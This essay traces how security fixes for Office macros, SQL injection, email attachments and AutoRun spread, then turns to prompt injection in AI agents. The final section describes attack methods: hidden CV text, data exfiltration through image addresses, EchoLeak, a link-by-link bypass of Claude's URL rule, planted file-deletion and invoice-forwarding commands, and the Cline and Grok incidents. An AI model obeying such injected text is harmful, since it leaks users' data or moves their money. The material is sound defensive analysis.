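The best evidence of what attackers did next comes from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Proofpoint sells email security, and its researchers analyse attacks by hand and group related messages into campaigns. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of VBA and Excel 4 macros in these campaigns fell by about 66%. Computer Weekly gives some of the numbers behind the percentages:

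| Campaigns using | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | About 21 |
| Container files | About 70 | Close to 200 |
| Windows shortcut files | Under 10 | Just over 70 |

A container file, such as a ZIP or a disk image, holds other files. Windows marked the container when someone downloaded it, but the document inside could lose the mark, and the user then saw the "Enable Content" button as before. A container could also deliver malware without a macro. One common method was to include a shortcut file, which looks like a link to a document but runs a command when opened.

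Proofpoint's most dramatic figure, a 1,675% rise in campaigns with shortcut files, is so large because the starting number was tiny. A rise from four campaigns to 71 would give the same percentage. Campaigns with container files rose by a smaller percentage but a larger number.

These figures have other limits. Proofpoint counted campaigns, so a million emails from a large gang could count the same as a small batch, and the count doesn't show how many victims opened the files. One campaign can also use both a container and a shortcut, so the rows in the table can't be added together. A single group can also move the totals. Use of Excel 4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the gang behind Emotet was unusually active, then fell when the gang tried other methods.

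Measuring from October 2021 doesn't seem to have exaggerated the fall. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021, or about 58 a month. The count for June 2022 was still about 64% below that average.

### A decline that began before the block

Proofpoint's data ends in June 2022, four weeks before ordinary subscribers got the VBA block. Only preview users had it by then, so the block itself can have caused very little of the fall in VBA macros.

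Sherrod DeGrippo, who led threat research at Proofpoint, told Computer Weekly that criminals had begun working on ways around the block when Microsoft announced it. This is plausible, because they had months of notice that their usual method would stop working, and containers and shortcuts were already available. Switching early let them test the alternatives while they could still go back to macros. The pause in July made no noticeable difference, which fits this explanation, since Microsoft had said it would restore the block.

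But the announcement was probably not the only cause. The Stack's *Hackers switch to ISO, RAR, LNK, as Microsoft blocks Macros* (2022) notes that Microsoft had already disabled Excel 4 macros for its business subscribers, so part of the combined 66% may reflect a block already in force. In *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022), Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary says that attackers had been diversifying for years and that the whole industry was watching macros more closely. Proofpoint's figures can't separate these causes, but they do show that attackers tried new methods before the old one failed.

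### Since the block

Later figures from two companies with different customers and different ways of counting show that the fall lasted. CyberScoop (2023) reported that in Proofpoint's data to March 2023, macros had "barely made an appearance" that year. IBM (2024) counted emails rather than campaigns and found 93% fewer with VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, with almost none after late March.

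Disk images were a popular replacement for macros in 2022, but by 2023 the most common type made up only 3% of the containers that IBM saw, probably because honest senders rarely email them, so filters can safely block them. Criminals next tried OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose pages can contain embedded files. TechSpot's *Malware delivery through Microsoft OneNote files is growing in a post-macro world* cites a Proofpoint count of six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. Microsoft blocked dangerous embedded files that April, and IBM saw very little of the method after March.

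Many attackers then turned to web links and to PDFs containing links, which are harder to block because a company can't refuse every email that contains a link or a PDF. Others went back to exploiting an Office bug that Microsoft had patched in 2017, hoping that some victims had never installed the patch. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* concludes that criminals no longer have one reliable technique and now change methods constantly, largely because of the macro block.

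Attackers have kept using shortcut files for longer than disk images or OneNote files. *Global Group ransomware gang running new campaign using Windows shortcut files* (2026) describes a large phishing campaign, discovered by the security company Forcepoint, in which emails with the subject "Your document" carried a shortcut that installed ransomware. The attackers still relied on people being willing to open a document, but they no longer needed Office to run their program.

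| Date | Office macros |
|---|---|
| First public description | September 1995 at the latest |
| First mass harm | March 1999; Concept was widespread earlier but did little damage |
| Structural fix available | 2001 with Office XP's strict default; 2016 for files from the internet only |
| Common use | July 2022 to January 2023 |
| Measured decline | October 2021 to 2023, by two separate counts |

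About 23 years passed between Melissa and common use of the lasting fix, compared with one to four years for emailed programs. Office XP, released two years after Melissa, blocked unsigned macros by default. The gap would have been much shorter if Microsoft had kept that default, but many offices refused to accept the restriction.

Macro attacks through emailed documents are now contained on up-to-date Windows computers, and there is better evidence that they declined than there is for SQL injection or cross-site scripting. A determined user can still unblock a harmful file, but too few seem to do so for criminals to bother. There is no comparable evidence that the total number of people infected through email fell.

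## What brought the structural fixes about

Office macros took about twenty years longer to fix than email attachments, although the same company controlled both products. The table gives the dates for all four cases, with the intervals in the last four rows. For cross-site scripting, it covers only pages built by a server.

| | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Email attachments | Office macros |
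|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | December 1998 | February 2000 | By June 1999 | By September 1995 |
| First mass harm | December 2007 to April 2008 | October 2005 | May 2000 | March 1999 |
| Structural fix available | 1992; 2004 for MySQL | 2011 | June 2000 | 2001; 2016 for internet files only |
| Common use | About 2015 | About 2010 for basic escaping only | 2001 to 2004 | July 2022 to January 2023 |
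| Measured decline | After about 2010, on expert judgement | Good evidence only at Google | Worms now rare, but no count | October 2021 to 2023 |
| Description to mass harm | 9 years | Nearly 6 years | About 1 year | 3½ years |
| Mass harm to available fix | Fix came 15 years earlier | About 6 years | 1 month | 2 years |
| Available fix to common use | 23 years | Not yet, after 15 years | 1 to 4 years | 21 years |
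| Mass harm to common use | 7 to 8 years | About 5 years for basic escaping | 1 to 4 years | 23 years |

Four cases are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. Somebody eventually built a fix in all of them, so we can't learn from them about flaws that nobody repaired. Microsoft made the main decisions in two of them, and none has a proper control group. The damage estimates are also uneven, and the highest for ILOVEYOU was more than a hundred times the lowest. But four cases are enough to rule out simple explanations, such as the idea that a fix that takes little effort always spreads quickly.

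### Mass harm

In every case, mass attacks came before the fix was widely used. Email attachments provide the best evidence that harm leads to fixes. Microsoft had worried that strong protection would make Outlook less appealing, but it announced the attachment block eleven days after the ILOVEYOU worm appeared.

Macros are the best evidence against this explanation. Office XP's strict default came two years after Melissa, but many organisations loosened it, and Microsoft itself made macros easier to enable once macro viruses had faded.

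By that time Microsoft had little reason to hurry. The *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) attributed only 0.3% of the infections it analysed to malware that spreads through Office macros. That figure probably left out documents that used a macro once to install something else, but macros were clearly not a leading concern. Mass harm can persuade a vendor to build a fix, but users may stop tolerating the fix's inconvenience once the attacks die down.

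### The Trustworthy Computing memo

A run of attacks in 2000 and 2001 changed Microsoft's policy for all its products. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to a news report cited in Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. The Nimda worm followed that year. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the two worms made some customers reconsider using the company's web server. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) also lists ILOVEYOU among the attacks that led to the new policy.

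Howard belonged to a small team that helped Windows developers write safer code but could not advise everyone. In late 2001, the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, paused their work to take security training and search for flaws. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder.

On 15 January 2002, Gates emailed every Microsoft employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had won customers by adding features, but that the features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. When employees had to choose between adding a feature and resolving a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". He also wanted products to be secure as soon as customers installed them, and announced training for all developers and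 an intensive review of Windows. He cited the Outlook changes as a good example, but The Register objected that Microsoft had made them only after "years of grinding public humiliation".

The Windows review halted development. Gates told customers that July that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped their normal work to examine millions of lines of code (CRN, *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*, 2002). Microsoft had expected the halt to last 30 days, but it lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Microsoft gave larger figures in an April 2003 article, of over 11,000 engineers and ten weeks.

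The clearest results were in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the memo. Microsoft had previously turned on most features a customer might want, but it now switched off or restricted more than 20 services by default, including the web server, which some customers had not known they were running. *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* (Howard, 2003) reports that Microsoft also made shared folders read-only by default. They had previously given everyone full control, and Nimda had copied itself into such folders. These changes made Windows less useful to other software companies, whose installation programs often assumed that the web server was running.

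Microsoft counted nine serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for its predecessor. Bulletins report known flaws, not attacks, and Microsoft had to grade the older ones in retrospect. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, although both worked on the programme. Customers had to buy the new version to benefit. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that servers with the safer design would take several years to make up even half of those in use.

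The memo had much less effect on the four cases in the table. Microsoft released the Outlook block and Office XP's strict macro default before Gates wrote it, and weakened the macro default in versions of Office that came out after the memo. Office developers still had to judge how much customers would miss a feature, and they judged that customers would miss macros a great deal.

### A vendor that can change the default

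Microsoft could change Outlook or Office for everyone who installed the next version, whereas nobody could do this for the world's websites. But having one vendor in charge did not guarantee a quick fix. The fix for email attachments was the quickest of the four, but the fix for macros took longer than any other that has reached common use, even though Microsoft controlled Office the whole time.

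After Microsoft announced its 2022 block on macros, even customers on the slowest update schedule had the block within a year. A vendor's control over the default affects how quickly a fix spreads, but not when the vendor decides to release it.

### AutoRun before and after

AutoRun, a Windows feature, is a better test of a default's effect, because Microsoft first released the fix as an option and later sent it to almost everyone. When someone plugged in a USB stick, AutoRun could start a program on it without asking. Malware on an infected computer would write a small instruction file to the stick, and the next computer to read that file would run the malware. An outsider's file could therefore act as an instruction, much like a macro in a document.

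Microsoft announced in April 2009 that AutoRun would no longer work for USB sticks in Windows 7. That November it offered the same change to users of older versions, who had to find and download it. In February 2011 it began sending the update automatically. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explains that Microsoft did not class it as a security update because AutoRun was working as designed: "it's not a bug, it's a feature". Some customers and hardware makers relied on AutoRun, and Microsoft wanted to give them time to adapt.

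Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* report what happened to infections by malware that can spread through AutoRun:

| Windows version | Automatic update in February 2011 | Change in infection rate, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | Down 62% |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | Down 68% |
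| Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | Down 82% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No, because support had ended | Little change |
| Windows 7 | Not needed | Little change |

The last two rows are a rough control group. If this malware had been declining for some other reason, infections should have fallen on those computers too. The comparison is imperfect because people with an unsupported version of XP may have differed from other users in many ways. But the drops were large and came soon after the update.

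Other figures for the same change depend on the starting point. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compares May 2011 with 2010 and gives falls of 59% for XP and 74% for Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports a drop from about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. That 78% fall starts from a peak eight months before the automatic update, so the update may not explain all of it.

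Microsoft also couldn't tell how each computer became infected, since much of this malware had several ways to spread. Faulhaber and colleagues divided infections equally among the known routes. The Conficker worm had four, two of which used AutoRun, so they assigned half of its infections to AutoRun. By this method, AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections they analysed in the first half of 2011. The true share could be quite different, but this uncertainty does not explain the sharp fall in infections in the months after the update.

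The optional download had been available for fifteen months before the automatic update, and infections peaked during that time. More than 500 million computers installed the fix once Microsoft sent it out automatically. Computers that already had protection also faced fewer infection attempts, probably because fewer infected machines were spreading the malware. Users lost little, since they could still install software from a USB stick by hand, and Microsoft supplied a tool to reverse the change.

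When The Register asked why Microsoft had not acted sooner, a company manager replied that the industry had only just agreed that it was time. After the fix, IT Business Edge's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* described another significant rise in AutoRun infections, even though up-to-date versions of Windows ignored the instruction file on a USB stick.

### Penalties and rules

SQL injection is the only one of the four cases with a record of formal enforcement, so it offers the best evidence that outside pressure brought about the structural fixes. Even that evidence is weak, because the FTC's orders and the payment-card rules came years before the mass attacks of 2008 and neither required parameterised queries. The email attachment case counts against this explanation, since Microsoft acted within days without a regulator's order, although analysts listed possible legal liability among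 its reasons.

Cash machines provide stronger evidence that liability matters. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how countries treated customers who disputed a withdrawal. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

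Software vendors have not faced a comparable rule in any of the four cases. The FTC acted against retailers, not the makers of their software. These cases therefore can't show whether strict liability for vendors would have worked. In SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), a newsletter item on the US government's SQL injection alert, an editor suggests that such alerts could eventually help people sue vendors that ship vulnerable products.

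### Fixes that cost users little

The macro case is the best evidence that loss of usefulness affects whether a fix lasts, because Microsoft tried two versions. Office XP's default disabled even unsigned macros written by an organisation's own staff, and many organisations loosened it. The 2022 block left most of those macros working, and it has lasted. Criminals were also much more active in 2022, which may have made customers more willing to accept a block.

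SQL injection counts against this explanation. Parameterised queries took away almost nothing that users valued, yet they took more than fifteen years after the first public warning to become routine. Many programmers had heard the advice. In an earlier column for Windows developers, Howard had asked readers to find the mistake in some code. The June 2003 article reported that several had recognised it as SQL injection. It also told readers to use parameters, more than four years before the mass attacks.

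A fix seems more likely to stay in place if it removes little functionality, but that doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to install it. Website owners had to rewrite working queries for no visible benefit. The Outlook block removed more functionality, but it spread faster because people got it with their next copy of Outlook.

### New tools in place of old ones

Programmers adopted web frameworks mainly to build sites faster, and the frameworks included parameterised queries. PHP's developers went further and removed the old database functions. SQL injection is therefore the best example of replacing old tools to fix a vulnerability, and replacement also helped to spread basic escaping on web pages. Similarly, AT&T had earlier installed faster signalling in the telephone network, which also ended the whistlers' trick.

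According to Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, almost any program on Windows 95 could change any data on the computer. Thousands of programs relied on this, so Microsoft could not simply remove that access. Instead, it moved users to a separate line of Windows with a safer design, which reached the mainstream with Windows XP in the 2000s.

Replacing old software did not by itself make macros safe. Customers bought several new versions of Office between 1997 and 2022, but every version had to run the macros in their old documents. Office 2010 was newer than Office XP but less safe. Replacement removes a flaw only if the new product drops the dangerous behaviour, and vendors are reluctant to drop anything that customers' existing work depends on. Replacement also leaves old code in use for years, as Clop's attack on MOVEit showed.

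None of these explanations covers all four cases, though they fit together reasonably well. Attacks gave vendors a reason to act, and a change of default or a popular new tool delivered the fix to people who would never have looked for it. Users then kept the fix if it did not interfere too much with their work. This account still doesn't explain why a vendor with a workable fix might leave it switched off for years.

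### Anderson's economic account

Anderson argues that insecurity often comes from incentives rather than from technical difficulty. Software markets have three features that favour whoever gets in early:

- A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.
- The first copy is expensive to make, but further copies cost very little.
- Customers who have built their work around one product find it costly to switch.

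Together these tend to produce one dominant firm, so a vendor that delays its product to make it safer may lose the whole market. The vendor also needs other companies to write programs for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considers it rational in many markets to follow the motto "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The vendor's customers bear most of the losses from attacks.

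Getting security right later is difficult if the vendor repairs one flaw at a time. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match the stated hours, but the correct figures strengthen the point.) A structural fix is one way around this problem, because a single change removes many bugs.

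Macros fit this account best. They encouraged companies to build their own tools inside Office, which made Office harder to leave, while the damage from Melissa fell on the organisations that had to shut down their email. Companies had likewise built thousands of custom systems on Outlook. Microsoft changed its approach to security when attacks began to threaten its own sales, which is consistent with this account.

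With cross-site scripting, browser makers had a similar motive to keep allowing scripts inside pages, because visitors bore much of the harm. Google has done the most to contain the problem. It makes a browser and also suffers directly when its own sites are attacked.

SQL injection fits less well, because writing a parameterised query takes hardly any longer than joining strings. The rush to release a product also can't explain much of a delay that lasted more than fifteen years, although an editor at SANS blames a culture in which "Ship Fast" always beats "Secure by Design". Another part of Anderson's paper, on used cars, is more helpful. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them. Companies that bought MOVEit couldn't easily inspect its database code either, so a vendor that had paid for a thorough review would have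 struggled to charge more for the software.

AT&T does not fit this account well. It bore the first loss from every stolen call, yet took roughly twenty years to replace the signalling tones, so a vendor may wait even when it bears the losses itself.

### The case for waiting

AT&T's delay may have been sensible, since fraud cost it a tiny fraction of its long-distance revenue. Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, applies similar reasoning to computers in general. Security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to use, so people learn from experience how little they can get away with. Because they had suffered little damage, they concluded that they didn't need much.

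In an essay that Schneier quotes in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that the world has done remarkably well despite a rising number of breaches, and that none of the predicted digital catastrophes has happened. On this view, the improvised repairs of the past few decades were a reasonable response to a modest problem.

Attempts to quantify the trade-off are not very convincing. Fortune (2015) described a forecast that the total benefits of being connected would exceed the costs by nearly $160 trillion by 2030, even though yearly costs might overtake yearly benefits as early as 2018. Its writer doubted the assumptions behind these figures. The figures also compare an insecure internet with no internet, while customers needed to know whether a feature was worth more with a weak default than with a safer one.

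The case for waiting to fix Office macros was stronger in 2001 than from 2016 on. Organisations that rejected Office XP's strict default would otherwise have lost macros they used every day, and attacks were then becoming less common. From 2016, Microsoft had a block that left a company's own macros alone, but it kept that block off for most customers for another six years. The case for waiting was always weak for SQL injection, because safe queries took almost nothing away from users.

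## Prompt injection in AI agents and why organisations deploy them anyway

Organisations that deploy AI agents are accepting prompt injection, a flaw that became public in September 2022. Researchers have since shown many times that it can be exploited, and criminals have begun to try, but there are still few confirmed losses. Vendors warn customers about the flaw but still ship the agents, much as Microsoft shipped Word 97 with a warning about macros.

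### How outside text redirects an agent

A language model receives a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. An agent combines such a model with a program that assembles the text and runs tools. Suppose that the recruiter in David C's example lets the program send email as well as score CVs. It would then work roughly like this:

1. The developer's standing instructions tell the model to score CVs against a list of requirements and explain how to request a tool, such as email.
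2. The recruiter types a request, perhaps "Score this morning's applications".
3. The program fetches the CVs and copies out their text. If a candidate has typed a line in white letters on a white page, the recruiter can't see it, but the program copies it with the rest.
4. The program joins the instructions, the request and the CVs into one sequence, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words).
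5. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete.
6. If the reply asks for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and goes back to the fifth step.

The developer can put markers around each CV to label it as data. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to give some text more weight. A hidden instruction to approve the candidate can therefore make approval more likely, just as the same instruction from the recruiter would. The attack doesn't always succeed, because a model can respond differently to identical text.

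If a candidate's CV contains a prompt injection, a chatbot with no tools could only give the recruiter a wrong score, while an agent with email access could send the other candidates' CVs to a stranger. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Those tools often return more text from outsiders, so a long task gives an attacker many chances to inject instructions.

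Prompt injection can succeed without the user doing anything careless, whereas a victim of ILOVEYOU had to open an attachment. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent an account holder €0.02 with an instruction in the transfer description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description along with the amounts, and its answer became a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The testers' company sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from publicising such flaws, but the attack is simple, since anyone who knows an account number can write in the description field.

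### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains when this weakness lets an attacker steal data. The agent needs three capabilities at once:

- access to private data, such as email or company files
- exposure to untrusted content, which is anything an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to outside content, or its ability to send information out stops an attacker from stealing data through prompt injection. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only its owner's files, the attacker has nowhere to put an instruction. If it can't send information out, the attacker may still mislead it, but the data stays where it is.

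A useful assistant tends to have all three capabilities. An email assistant reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. Users can also create the combination by connecting one tool that reads their files and another that browses the web. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offered a single connector with all three. Through it, an agent could read private code, read bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

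It is often hard to spot how data can leave an agent. A web address can contain text, so an agent can leak a customer list by displaying a picture whose address includes the list. The attacker's server records the address when the user's browser requests the picture. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of blog posts, includes several such cases. In one, Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, had used Content Security Policy to limit the sites its pages could load images from. One approved domain had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data there. Roth and colleagues had found the same mistake on ordinary websites.

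Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without asking for approval. When the user opened such an email, images in it could send download links for the user's files to an attacker, even though the email itself stayed in the user's inbox.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul got past a rule that limited which web addresses Anthropic's Claude could open. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. This prevented an attacker from making Claude build an address out of private data. But Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it has since stopped Claude from following such links.

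The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but other attacks require fewer conditions. The hidden line in the CV causes harm even though no private data leaves the recruiter's computer. An agent that can make payments or delete files is dangerous whenever it reads a stranger's text, so David C's advice about tools covers more cases than the trifecta does.

### What researchers have demonstrated

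Reports of prompt injection mix demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product they control. An attempt is hostile text planted to target real victims, and its result is usually unknown. A confirmed loss has an identifiable victim. Only confirmed losses show how much harm the flaw has caused so far.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text. In many early examples, people typed hostile text into a chatbot themselves. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, such as the hidden line in the CV. Willison lists 14 products, including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, in which data-stealing attacks became public between April 2023 and February 2025.

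The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their email and documents. The researchers sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files and put private information into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, sending the information with the request. The employee did not have to click a link or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

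According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This protects customers against the published attack, but the model still follows instructions in the content it reads, so the next researcher only needs to find another route. AT&T's filters against blue boxes had the same limitation.

The demonstrations have continued as agents have gained more tools. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser, and the memory that agents keep between tasks. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a November study by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.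 *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

Incident databases can make demonstrated attacks look like actual losses. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* covers flaws that Capsule Security found in agent-building products from Microsoft and Salesforce. An AI-generated explanation on the page classifies the case as an incident with realised harm but names no victim. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate the damage.

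### Attempts on websites and in email

The broadest search for real attacks is a study that Google's threat intelligence teams published in April 2026. It covered Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. The teams first searched for phrases common in known attacks. Most of these matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by intent, and people checked the results.

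Much of the genuine planted text was harmless too. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people planting text were experimenting or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

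The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so this could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media. Searching for familiar phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks than original ones, which may partly explain why the attempts looked unsophisticated. Google acknowledges that it could have missed unusual wording.

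Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers were sharing tools. By the summer, criminals had clearer financial aims. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

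Attackers have also added hidden instructions to ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign analysed by Barracuda, an email security company. Each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and invisible text for the recipient's AI assistant. Even if the recipient ignored the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how many people received the emails.

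On 22 October 2026, attackers tried to exploit agents' ability to act by sending financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000 (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Invisible text contained instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts-payable department. An invoice forwarded from inside the company would look more trustworthy than one from outside. Sublime Security, which detected the campaign, tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. Trent reports no successful theft.

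Prompt injection attempts take the sender almost no money or effort. Someone already sending a fake invoice can add a hidden instruction for AI agents, and the fraud can still work if the agent ignores it. Attempts are therefore likely to become common even if few succeed, and their number alone is a poor measure of the damage they do.

### Confirmed losses

A prompt injection led to the compromise of the AI coding tool Cline in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands and change files. On 9 February, after getting no response from Cline, the researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how a report's title could redirect the agent. Eight days later, an outsider released a tampered version of Cline.

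SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the attacker had obtained a token for publishing new versions of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a bug report with a prompt injection in its title. The tampered version was available for about eight hours and silently installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, with full access to the computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of people affected may be lower, since one developer can download a program several times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was far smaller than if the attacker had installed password-stealing software.

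The developers who downloaded Cline had not chosen to let an agent sort its bug reports, and most of them probably did not know about it. Cline saved staff time, while its users bore much of the risk. According to Anderson, this sort of arrangement leads companies to spend too little on security.

A confirmed theft followed in May. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. Grok reportedly translated it into English and included the name of Bankrbot, an agent that could move money from the wallet. Translation is normally harmless, but Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a genuine order and acted on it.

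CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* adds that a digital membership token had apparently expanded the wallet's permission to make transfers before the theft. CryptoSlate could not examine the original message because it had been deleted, so its exact wording is uncertain, though the loss of the money is much better established.

In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people would not take the risk seriously until that happened. The theft from Grok's wallet involved far less. Of these cases, Cline came closest to mass harm, but it was much smaller than ILOVEYOU.

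The low number of losses may not last. Google expects attacks to grow because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and criminals can use AI to cut costs. Some thefts may also go unnoticed, because when an attacker misuses an agent, the company's records show a trusted program doing things it has permission to do. SQL injection took nine years to go from public description to mass harm, so four years with little damage would be weak evidence that prompt injection is safe to ignore.

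### Shipping with a warning

Makers of AI agents have publicly acknowledged the weakness. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The article is about Gemini in Google's Workspace office software, which Google was already selling.

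Google was equally open about Antigravity, a programming tool it released in November 2025. Its page for bug hunters listed data theft and malicious code execution through prompt injection as known issues it was working to fix, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them. One researcher who reported a data leak said Google had classed it as intended behaviour. Microsoft had said much the same about SQL Server in 1998.

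In June 2026 OpenAI began to release Lockdown Mode, a stronger security setting, off by default, that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to other websites. According to OpenAI's help page, the mode is meant to block the last stage of data theft and does not keep hostile instructions out of the content ChatGPT reads. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it "is not meant for everyone" and has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" that people at higher risk should find worthwhile. Willison likes the design but points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Office 2016's macro block was also a good defence that was off by default, and most customers never turned it on.

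In November 2025, Microsoft warned on its support page for experimental agent features in Windows 11 that hostile content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. The features were off by default, and Microsoft advised people to understand the risks before turning them on.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, as a "research preview" in January 2026. It warned users about prompt injection and said the industry was still working on agent safety. Cowork could send data only to a short list of approved sites. By 14 January, days after the release, PromptArmor had found that Anthropic's own service was on the list, so an attacker could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. This serious flaw did not slow the release, and by 16 January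 Anthropic had extended Cowork from its $100 and $200 monthly plans to the $20 plan.

With these warnings, vendors leave customers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, although customers know much less about it. When researchers found a similar vulnerability in the agents of the note-taking service Notion, Willison observed that Notion let users choose which outside services to connect, though they were unlikely to understand the threat.

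Asking for approval before each action does not solve this either. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, the testers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, but the result is believable because most volunteers in Gutfleisch and colleagues' study of Office macros also clicked through the prompts.

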